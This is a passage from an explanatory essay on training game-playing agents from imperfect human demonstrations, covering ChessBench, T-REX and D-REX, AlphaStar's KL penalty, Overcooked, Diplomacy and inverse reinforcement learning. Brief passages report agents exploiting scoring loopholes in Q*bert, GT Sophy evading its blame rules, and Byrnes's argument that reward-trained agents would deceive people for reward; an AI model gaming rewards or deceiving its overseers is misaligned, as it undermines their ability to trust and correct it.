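The best strategy is to join one player's opening to another's finish, which is called trajectory stitching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes poor stitching as the central limitation of models that are given a desired score, and covers later versions designed to stitch better. *DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews other successors that replace the desired score with a short demonstration, a future situation or a learned description of the task. It concludes that the choice of label is central to how well such models generalise.

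Scores also mix skill with luck. Conditioning the model on a win has the same drawback as keeping only the winners' games, because both favour taking the poisoned pawn if weak opponents fail to punish it.

Conditions other than skill, such as time pressure, can matter too. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) gives a chess model the clock, the time limit and the recent pace of play. A model without this information plays better than people who are short of time, because it averages over hurried and unhurried moves. The conditioned model is meant to reproduce mistakes made in a hurry, but a user who wanted to avoid them could set these inputs to show plenty of time.

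### Replacing the players' moves

A more thorough remedy is to keep the positions people reached but ignore which moves they played. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million Lichess games, removed duplicates and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in the remaining 530 million. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, which would have taken one processor about 24 years in total. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion evaluations, each an estimated chance of winning.

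The researchers then trained networks to predict these evaluations. To choose a move, a network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without searching ahead. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. The players in the original games were much weaker on average, so their mistakes did not limit how well the network played.

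Against other programs, the same network was rated only 2299, while the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2713. The researchers suggest that people resign in lost positions where programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical errors more severely, and that the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable.

The paper includes an experiment labelled "behavioral cloning", but that network copied Stockfish's best move and not the player's. It shows how much depends on the kind of judgement the teacher supplies. The team trained small networks on positions from a million games, with three different targets:

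| What the network predicted | Puzzles solved | Relative rating, same games | Relative rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each legal move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| The value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Part of the first network's advantage came from having about 30 times as many examples, one for each legal move. But with equal numbers of examples, it was still 252 points ahead of the clone, enough to score about 81% against it. A clone of a perfect player is trained only on the right move, with no information about whether the alternatives are nearly as good or lose at once. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this may explain much of the clone's disadvantage.

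The ChessBench study did not include the same network trained on the players' own moves, which would have measured the benefit of relabelling directly. The nearest comparison is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, which was rated 1755 against programs and solved 66.5% of puzzles, compared with 95.4% for the largest ChessBench network. The two models differ in size, input and training, so the gap cannot be attributed to relabelling alone.

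Relabelling also makes bad play useful. After a player loses the queen for nothing, Stockfish's evaluations show how best to continue, so the network gets examples of recovery that a strong player's games would rarely provide. When the researchers narrowed the range of positions by sampling them as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings dominated, the share of puzzles the network solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

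The method introduced faults that no player had. In a completely winning position, many moves have an estimated chance of winning close to 100%, so the network may switch between plans and never finish the game. The researchers used Stockfish to choose the move in these positions, so the rating of 2895 includes a little help. The network also receives only the current board, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. The program had to check for this separately.

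*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) later used the same method, training a new network on the judgements of Stockfish 17 to produce moves for any arrangement of pieces. But relabelling depends on a teacher that is better than the demonstrators, and few activities have one. It also removes whatever was human about the play. Monroe and colleagues treat this kind of training as separate from research on models meant to understand and suit human players.

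### Learning from ranked runs

Where no engine can supply the right action, a person may still be able to tell which of two runs was better. T-REX, short for "trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation", uses such rankings to estimate what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trained a reward model that gives every moment of a run a number. If r(A) and r(B) are the totals for two runs, the predicted probability that B is the better one is

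P(B better than A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the numbers to match the rankings as closely as possible. A new agent then uses reinforcement learning to maximize this predicted reward, and it may collect more than any demonstrator did. For example, if runs that destroy more bricks rank higher, the agent can learn to destroy more bricks than anyone in the data.

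The researchers tested T-REX on Atari games with 12 demonstrations each, ranked by their true scores. They hid the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't simply read it. In the main test, the demonstrators were partly trained programs. A second test used novice human players:

| Game | Demonstrators | Best demonstration | T-REX average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Programs | 1,332 | 3,336 |
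| Breakout | Programs | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | Programs | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | Programs | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | Programs | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | Programs | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | Programs | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | Programs | 600 | 1,033 |
| Q*bert | People | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | People | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | People | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | People | 2,600 | 0 |
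| Ms. Pac-Man | People | 1,360 | 551 |

T-REX beat the best program in seven games out of eight but the best person in only three out of five. Each figure is the best of three training attempts, so they overstate its typical performance. Its clear failures were in games that involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. In Pong, where the agent did only a little better than its demonstrators, the reward model gave higher scores to long games without a decisive result.

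Results with machine-made demonstrations may not carry over to human ones. Stanford AI Lab trained robot arms on recordings of mixed quality from both sources. With recordings from programs at various stages of training, an offline reinforcement-learning method called BCQ succeeded at lifting an object 91.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a clone. On a task with a can, using recordings from six people of varying skill, BCQ succeeded 62.7% of the time and a similar method 22.0%, while a clone that took recent history into account succeeded every time. Park and Levine found that history made their clones worse, so its value evidently depends on the task. Human demonstrators differ in style as well as skill, which may make it harder to work out which actions led to success.

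The rankings don't have to be exact. Brown and colleagues also asked paid crowdworkers to watch pairs of the programs' runs and pick the better one. The majority verdicts agreed with the true scores between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, yet T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, a racing game where the verdicts were barely better than chance, T-REX scored almost nothing. On simulated robots, the order in which a learning program produced its runs often worked about as well as a true ranking. For human players, this suggests ranking a person's later games above their earlier ones, which a game server could do without human raters.

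*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that needs no human rankings. D-REX trains a clone, then runs it with varying shares of random actions, from 2% to 100% in the Atari tests. It assumes that more randomness means worse play, ranks the runs accordingly and passes them to T-REX. The demonstrators were again partly trained programs. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including six of seven Atari games. The exception was Pong, where it averaged −9.5 compared with the clone's 8.6.

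The paper also gives a condition under which an agent is sure to beat its demonstrators' average:

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

J is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The largest error in the learned reward for any situation is e, and d measures how much the situations the agent reaches differ from those the best possible policy would reach. With γ = 0.99, an error of e = 0.01 accounts for a loss of 2 points. The guarantee holds only if the demonstrators could improve by more than these losses, so it covers poor demonstrators more easily than good ones.

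D-REX can correct scattered slips but cannot identify a shared bad habit. It is built on the assumption that whatever becomes rarer as the clone acts more randomly is something the demonstrators wanted, and this includes fixed habits as well as skilful moves. If every player pauses to shoot at chickens, random actions disrupt that too, and the reward model may learn that shooting chickens is part of the goal. T-REX can identify a shared bad habit if the runs differ in how much of it they contain and the ranking puts the worse runs lower.

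Both methods can also produce exploits that no one demonstrated. In Q*bert, T-REX found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, and D-REX used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both tricks raise the score, which was the only measure of performance in these tests.

### Steering an agent in *Bleeding Edge*

Jelley and colleagues combined selection and ranking in the commercial game *Bleeding Edge*. They used only the start of a match, when players run from one of four starting points to one of three launch pads that throw them onto the main island. The run takes about ten seconds if done well. People use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used a particular one.

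First they trained a network by behaviour cloning on all 9,875 hours of unfiltered play. It took the last three seconds of video as input and controlled the buttons and both sticks of a gamepad. In 1,000 attempts, it reached a pad 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as people do. The failures are weak evidence of aimless players in the data, because the recordings cover 13 characters while the test used only one, and the agent started each attempt without the preceding footage it would have had in training.

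They then tuned the network on 300 selected runs, 100 to each pad, all successful and by the character used in the test. The success rate rose to 89%, with the successful runs spread fairly evenly over the three pads. Selection had fixed most of the failures to reach a pad, but the agent still did not favour any one pad.

The researchers recorded 2,400 of the tuned agent's runs and ranked them. A run to the desired pad ranked above a run to another pad, which ranked above a run that reached no pad. Within each group, faster runs ranked higher. They then trained a reward model on comparisons between runs, using the agent's own internal summary of the video as input. After about 100 comparisons, the model could pick the better of two unseen runs more than 90% of the time. A person could have made that many comparisons in under an hour.

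A cruder reward model, which received random summaries of the images, became less accurate on runs to the right pad as its training data grew, falling to about 20%. The researchers suspect that it had learned to give higher rewards to short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad began.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which made the actions in highly rewarded runs more likely. The agent made 9,600 practice runs, about a day of play. The researchers tried a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the tuned clone but found it unnecessary, probably because they were adjusting only the last part of the network. Reinforcement learning worked well for the left pad, but success on the right pad, which looks just as easy, stalled at around 40%.

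The tuned agent's earlier runs explained why it stalled near 40%. Of the runs that reached the right pad, only 1% had started on the right side of the island. Since the three pads were about equally popular and half the runs started on each side, an agent starting on the right would have gone to the right pad well under 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries, so it had very little to strengthen in those runs. An agent that learned to reach the right pad only from the left side would succeed in at most half its runs, which fits the stall.

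The untuned clone took more varied routes. When the researchers gave it the same reward training, its success rates for the two pads were closer to equal, but it improved more slowly and its final success rates were lower. Tuning on 300 chosen runs had therefore made the agent both more reliable and less varied. Balancing those runs by pad had not ensured that the agent would still try every pad from every starting point.

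Another round of selection solved the problem. The reward model scored 1,000 of the tuned agent's runs, and the researchers trained the agent by behaviour cloning on the best 20% before starting reinforcement learning. This made runs to the intended pad common enough for the reward to take effect, and the agent then reached whichever pad the researchers chose almost every time.

The study shows that a few comparisons can steer a clone towards one of several common human habits. It provides less evidence that they can remove bad behaviour. Malicious play motivated the work, but the experiments tested only the choice between three legitimate pads. The preferences also came from a rule that never made a mistake, whereas the crowdworkers who judged Atari runs were often wrong. Sabotage is harder to recognise than arrival at a pad, and people may disagree about what counts as sabotage.

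### What filtering throws away

The 300 runs were chosen to be clean, so they also contained no examples of a player missing the pad or recovering from a miss. Jelley and colleagues trained one agent on these runs alone, without the 9,875 hours of general play. It failed to reach any pad about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the agent that had both kinds of training. When it missed a pad and hit the wall behind, it kept running into the wall, because it had never seen that view and moving forward was the most common action. The agent with general training sometimes hit the same wall, but it then turned round and went back to the pad. The researchers saw this while watching the agents and didn't count how often it happened, but it is what one would expect from compounding error.

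An agent that learns from everyone first and from selected runs afterwards can therefore keep some of the recoveries, while an agent that sees only the selected runs never learns them. Even then, tuning can narrow the agent's behaviour, as the right pad showed. A researcher can check for this by counting how often the tuned agent still tries each option from each kind of starting situation, not just overall.

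Some recent work tries to avoid discarding any demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method that infers from mixed recordings how skilled the demonstrators are, without anyone ranking them. It criticises T-REX for needing that ranking, and D-REX for assuming that the demonstrators are all alike and that random actions always make play worse, which may not be true in complex games. It adds that both methods finish learning the reward before training an agent, which may then reach situations the demonstrations never covered, where the reward could be wrong. But a method that infers skill would still give full weight to a highly skilled but abusive player.

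A filter for manners would need a different standard, and it could cause the same kind of loss as the filter for clean runs. If a developer removed every match in which someone sabotaged their own team, the remaining recordings would contain no examples of teammates coping with sabotage. An agent trained only on those matches would, like the agent at the wall, have no example to follow the first time a human teammate sabotaged it. Removing only the saboteur's actions, and keeping those of the other seven players, would avoid much of this problem.

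## What remains of human habits after reinforcement learning?

Filtering can remove a bad habit only if someone has recognised it. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it should remove a copied blunder that loses games even if nobody has noticed it. But many game-playing systems start from human play, and designers deliberately keep some of them close to it, so habits that do little harm to results can survive.

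### How AlphaStar used human games

*StarCraft II* players gather resources, put up buildings, produce armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the game. DeepMind first trained a clone on 971,000 replays by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, then tuned it on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. On the public server, the clones' ratings averaged 3,699, above 84% of players but near the bottom of the range they had learned from.

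In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan writes that he had not expected imitation to work at all in a game with thousands of decisions, because errors compound. He suggests that a large set of recordings by players of varied skill may contain enough recoveries from mistakes for an agent to learn from.

In the reinforcement learning stage that came next, AlphaStar received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and played against a changing "league" of other agents. But it had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so it was very unlikely to find a new strategy by chance. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well.

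The team used human play in three ways to prevent this. Every agent started as a copy of the clone. During training, a KL penalty discouraged each agent from moving its action probabilities away from the clone's. Finally, the team summarised the strategy of each human game in a set of statistics, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. The main agents sometimes received the statistics of a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following them. An agent might therefore have to practise an aircraft strategy long before it could win with one.

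### Which habits a KL penalty keeps

A common form of the penalty asks the agent to maximise

expected reward − λ KL(π ‖ π_human)

where π is the agent's policy, π_human is the clone's and λ sets the price of departing from human play. For a single decision in which the value Q(a) of each action is known, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π_human(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The agent starts with the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value. With a very large λ it plays like the clone, and with a λ near zero it plays the most valuable action that people ever choose. If the clone gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the agent never plays it, however good it is.

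The formula has different effects on different kinds of flaw. The table assumes a choice between two actions, with value measured as the chance of winning:

| Behaviour | Effect on chance of winning | Among players | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake that a minority make | −20 points | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| Mistake that most make | −20 points | 60% | 17% | 3% |
| Needless click, or an insult | None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
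| Exploit | +20 points | 10% | 45% | 86% |

A low sampling temperature would make the majority's mistake more common, but this method nearly removes it because the values add information about which action is better. Behaviour that doesn't affect the result stays at exactly the human rate, and exploits that win games become more common. AlphaStar's training combined several terms and had to estimate values from play, so the formula describes it only roughly.

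### What the human data added

To measure how much each use of human data helped, Vinyals and colleagues trained simpler versions of AlphaStar on one map, with both sides playing the same one of the game's three alien races. They rated these versions on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot scores 418:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
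| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy statistics as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning that started from human play but was free to drift from it scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Keeping the agent close to human play during training added another 380 points. So the human games helped mainly by preserving a range of strategies that the agent would otherwise have lost in training, and less by supplying good moves.

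The version without human data might have improved with longer training, because the team limited these runs. It was also tested against agents that had started from human play, which could have put an unfamiliar style at a disadvantage. But it was rated 269 points below even the "very easy" bot, so an unfamiliar style was probably not its main problem.

The full AlphaStar system trained for 44 days and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. Some human habits seem to have survived. AlphaStar could select any group of units anywhere on the map, which people can't do as flexibly, but it did not seem to take advantage of this. Vinyals and colleagues attribute that to its initial training on human games.

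Other parts of AlphaStar's play were less human. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the article that accompanied the paper, quotes the professional player Diego Schwimer, who thought the agent's strategies and style were entirely its own.

### Did copied clicks loosen the speed limit?

The best-known argument about an inherited habit concerns an earlier version of AlphaStar, which beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind's January announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), put the agent's average speed at about 280 actions per minute, lower than either player's, and attributed this partly to its having imitated human play. The announcement credited the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking.

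Many viewers disagreed, because AlphaStar had controlled its units in battle with a speed and precision that no person could match. In an essay, Aleksi Pietikäinen blamed an inherited habit. *StarCraft* players often "spam click", repeating a command or switching between groups of units to no effect. According to Boing Boing's summary, he argued that AlphaStar had picked up this habit from the replays and could not unlearn it. DeepMind then had to relax the speed limit, and the agent learned to win with bursts of superhuman speed.

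Each step of this argument needs its own evidence. The first step is plausible, since AlphaStar's developers said at the time that its needless move commands might well come from imitation. The formula above also suggests that the habit could last, because a needless click does the agent no harm unless it is close to its speed limit.

The last step also has good support. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reviewed replays of the MaNa games and of 15 matches between professionals. On six occasions in combat, AlphaStar averaged more than 500 actions per minute for over five seconds. Korzekwa found no clear case of a person doing this, although he judged for himself when players were fighting. DeepMind had meanwhile added a note to its announcement saying that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

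But these bursts contained no spam clicks. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster* pointed out that a click cannot be both spam and an effective action, so the more AlphaStar spammed, the less its speed helped it. The commenter conceded that Pietikäinen could still be right if AlphaStar had first needed a loose limit on its actions because of its spam and later used the spare actions for fighting.

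The middle step, from the copied habit to the loose limit, is conjecture. A reader quoted in Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* says the essay itself contains the phrase "This is pure speculation". Others replied that DeepMind could easily have dealt with spam clicks by giving the agent a tiny penalty for each click, or by rerunning the human games and deleting clicks that changed nothing.

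Human spam could have loosened the limit in a simpler way. The developers said they had based the limit on statistics of human play, which include people's needless clicks. In the second game, MaNa's speed peaked at 615 actions per minute early on, while he kept switching between his workers and his main building. AlphaStar peaked at 495, in a battle. A limit that looks fair by this measure lets a program use for fighting the actions that a person makes just to keep busy.

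DeepMind later tightened the limit to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute, including camera movements. The game's own counter can record up to three actions for each one that DeepMind counts. Korzekwa found that the agents people believed to be the new AlphaStar peaked at about 380 actions per minute on the game's counter, and that this peak came outside combat.

Vinyals and colleagues report that the new limit did not weaken even the pure clone, which should have had the most spam. This counts against the idea that copied clicks made a strict limit unworkable. However, the new limit ignored duplicate actions, so repeated clicks may not have used up the allowance. DeepMind did not report a direct test, such as training one agent on the original replays and another on replays without the needless clicks, under the same strict limit.

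The later agents also had faults they probably didn't copy from human players. Korzekwa describes replays in which they walled themselves into their own base or kept to a failing plan, which skilled players almost never do.

### Go without human games

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves in human games. It then improved through reinforcement learning and chose its moves by searching ahead. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human data. It started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee (DeepMind, 2017).

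That score doesn't cleanly measure how much human data weakened AlphaGo, because DeepMind had also improved the network and the training method. For a fairer comparison, the AlphaGo Zero paper describes a network of the same design trained on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations.

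In the original AlphaGo, reinforcement learning produced a network that beat the pure clone of human play in about 80% of their games, yet the full program played better when the clone suggested moves for its search than when the stronger network did. The developers thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on one. AlphaStar also benefited more from the variety in human play than from its quality.

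Programs could learn Go without human games but apparently could not learn StarCraft without them, partly because Go gives a beginner useful feedback from the start. A game of Go ends after a few hundred moves, and someone wins even if both sides play at random. The program can also search ahead because it knows the rules and sees the whole board. In StarCraft, almost any random early action takes workers away from gathering resources, and the result comes thousands of actions later.

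Minecraft is closer to StarCraft in this respect. Baker and colleagues rewarded their video-trained clone for each step towards a diamond pickaxe, which takes a proficient player over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions to make. A network that started from random behaviour never learned to gather wood reliably. One that started from the general clone learned to mine iron ore but not to smelt it. Only the clone that the team had also tuned on early-game play made diamond pickaxes, in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts. As with the launch pads in *Bleeding Edge*, reward could strengthen only what the agent already sometimes did. This team also used a KL penalty, to stop the agent from forgetting skills before they could earn a reward.

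### The case against human data

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, generalized from such results in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI developers have nearly used up the best human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitating people cannot produce discoveries nobody has made yet.

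They also expect models to inherit mistaken ways of thinking. They suggest that a system that had copied human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent can discover that an inherited assumption is false only by acting on it and observing the result. They distrust rewards based on a person's opinion of an untried plan for the same reason. An agent trained this way cannot find a good plan that the person underrates. They prefer rewards based on consequences, such as a student's exam results.

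The game results partly support this. AlphaGo Zero escaped human assumptions, but AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent needed human play before they could learn from experience. DeepMind's AlphaProof, the essay's example of success in mathematics, also began with about 100,000 human proofs before it generated millions of its own. Human data may therefore limit an agent that only imitates, but not one that goes on to learn from results.

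In a 2025 reply, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a different objection, that Silver and Sutton had no adequate plan for choosing the rewards. He argued that an agent trained on the signals they describe would have reason to deceive people whenever deception brought more reward. GT Sophy, which kept finding ways around its blame rules, is a small example of the problem.

### When a human habit is a convention

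In Go, an opponent who plays badly only makes winning easier, but a partner who plays unexpectedly can ruin a plan that depends on cooperation. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both step to their left or both step to their right. An agent that has only practised with copies of itself may have settled on the left, and it will then bump into people who keep to the right. Keeping to the right is a convention, and it would be a mistake only if it still caused problems when everyone did it.

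Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. The researchers trained some agents by self-play. For others, they trained a model to imitate recorded human players and used it as a fixed partner during reinforcement learning.

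The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. On average, agents trained with the human model did better with people, although the advantage varied from kitchen to kitchen. Only the partner model was trained to copy human play, and reinforcement learning taught the agents to work with its habits, including its hesitations and mistakes.

An agent can learn to work with people without human data. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with many self-play partners, including copies saved early in training, when they were still clumsy. It worked with people better than an agent trained with a human clone. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained agents with a single partner across an enormous number of generated kitchen layouts, and these agents also cooperated well with people they had never met. An agent that practises in one kitchen can memorise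 a routine, but facing a new layout each time forces it to learn more general habits, such as getting out of the way.

Both results suggest that the first self-play agents failed because their experience was too narrow. Varied experience can prepare an agent for many conventions, but it doesn't show which one a particular group of people uses. If half of all partners keep left and half keep right, the agent has to watch the person first, and in a corridor it may not have time.

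### Diplomacy without messages

*Diplomacy* combines competition with cooperation even when players can't send messages, because they can still support each other's armies. In the 2021 paper *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, researchers at Meta trained agents for this version by self-play alone. In a two-player variant, where there is nobody to cooperate with, their agent outplayed people. In the full seven-player game, it did poorly when the other players were agents that had learned from human data. The researchers took this as evidence that there are several stable ways to play the game, and that self-play can settle on one that people don't use.

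In 2022 Jacob and colleagues kept the search close to human play by applying the KL penalty to it, a method they called piKL. The formula for the best policy is the same as before, except that Q(a) now comes from looking ahead during the game.

In *Diplomacy*, the value of a player's move depends on what the other six do at the same time. The program therefore repeats the calculation for all seven players, updating each one's policy in response to the others until the averages settle. It keeps every player's policy close to the human clone, so it chooses moves suited to opponents who behave roughly like people.

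The resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as the clone did and played much better. In chess and Go, a similar penalty for straying from human choices made predictions more accurate than the clone's. Maia's developers had found that adding search made its predictions less accurate, but their version had no such penalty. Carlson's system also combines a human model with search, which helped mainly with strong players.

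However, a single λ has to serve two purposes. The program should assume that other players stay close to human habits, mistakes included, but it should be freer to depart from those habits when choosing its own move. A later version from Meta therefore used a range of values, with a high λ for modelling opponents and a lower one for its own play. The researchers also used this method in reinforcement learning and entered two of the resulting Diplodocus agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both agents had higher average scores than anyone who played more than two games. Cicero's planning program used the same approach.

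The tournament shows that an agent can stay near human play and still beat people, but it doesn't measure how much the penalty contributed, because no entrant was trained purely by self-play. The method also doesn't identify which human habits are conventions. It keeps any habit that doesn't lower the estimated value of a move, and those estimates are already based on the assumption that the other players will go on behaving like people.

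In 2025, Xu and colleagues extended the approach to language models with DipLLM, which they fine-tuned to play *Diplomacy* without messages. Its training target again balances value against closeness to human play. DipLLM outperformed Cicero at this version of the game with 1.5% as much training data. But the researchers tested it against other programs, so it may still be a poor ally for people.

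## Can people's values be inferred from flawed behaviour?

Reinforcement learning could make AlphaStar better than the players it imitated because winning or losing a game of *StarCraft II* provides a reward signal. Most of what people care about has no such score. Researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate one by finding rewards that would explain people's behaviour. A system could then pursue those rewards more skilfully than the people it learned from.

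In a 2000 paper quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons for trying to infer values from behaviour. One was to model how people and animals learn, and the other was to give an artificial agent a reward function that would let it act successfully. They added that a reward often describes behaviour far more briefly than a list of actions does; the aim of chess, for example, can be stated in one sentence.

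T-REX could learn a reward because someone had ranked the runs. Without a ranking, a researcher has to assume something about how people's actions relate to what they want.

### Working backwards from choices

The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, including its consequences, and β measures how reliably the person acts on that value. At β = 0, every action is equally likely (Chan, Critch and Dragan, *Human irrationality*, 2021). As β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best action.

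With only two actions, A and B, the formula reduces to

β × (Q(A) − Q(B)) = ln(P(A) / P(B))

Suppose 60% of players leave a poisoned pawn alone and 40% take it. The right-hand side is then ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The players' choices determine only the product on the left, so many combinations fit equally well:

| β | Value of leaving the pawn minus value of taking it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
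| 2 | 0.203 | Leaving it is slightly better, and players choose fairly carefully |
| 1 | 0.405 | Leaving it is better, and players choose less carefully |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | Leaving it is much better, and players choose almost at random |
| −1 | −0.405 | Taking it is better, and players tend to choose the worse move |

Every positive value of β gives the same answer about which move serves the players' aims, and β = −1 gives the opposite answer. A negative β could fit some online players, who lose on purpose to lower their rating and meet weaker opponents. Their moves could come either from wanting to win and choosing badly or from wanting to lose and choosing well.

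In chess, an engine can supply the values needed to calculate β. If Stockfish's estimated chance of winning is 20 percentage points higher after leaving the pawn, the gap is 0.2 and β is about 2. If 60% of players in another position capture a poisoned pawn, and this lowers their chance of winning by the same amount, the same calculation gives a β of about −2. These players still wanted to win but overlooked the refutation. A researcher who had no engine and assumed that β is always positive would conclude that they valued taking the pawn.

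### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this ambiguity. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, biases included. Applying it to the reward gives the person's policy:

p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more recordings cannot help. An ideal successor to Maia would provide that knowledge for chess players.

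Any reward fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce the same actions regardless. An obvious response is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By this standard, three absurd explanations do about as well as any:

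| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Acts as the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

The proof relies on the fact that any explanation that fits a player's behaviour must produce the player's policy when run, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, which makes it nearly as simple as any explanation can be. For example, one assumes that the planner always takes the highest immediate reward, which implies that a player who gives away the queen wanted to do so.

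Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if a sensible explanation fits a player's behaviour, it still fits after a minus sign is put in front of both the planner and the reward. A player who wants to win and chooses fairly well is then described as one who wants to lose and is bad at it. The minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so choosing the simpler explanation doesn't distinguish between the two. This result is harder to avoid than their other one because it holds however complicated the sensible explanation is.

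They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. Human biases vary in ways that are hard to summarise. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include such details and a judgement about which are mistakes. These judgements differ between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

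The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claims to languages in which basic operations, such as adding a minus sign or finding a maximum, are short. That seems fair, because otherwise the designer could build in the desired answer.

People still infer each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which aims are plausible and what counts as a mistake. Asking people directly still requires these assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour. A player's statement that she was trying to win is good evidence only if players usually mean what they say.

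One of their examples suggests another source of evidence. A poker player with a full house calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to him and want him to win, having judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Both explanations fit the same call. Watching her play other games would help in practice, but only with more assumptions about people. Examining the calculation behind the call could separate the two explanations, provided the observer knew what each part of the calculation stood for. Researchers can use probes to look for such parts in a network like Maia-2, but doing so in a human brain is much harder.

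### Assuming or learning how people err

In practice, researchers supply some of the missing assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) assumed that people can hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

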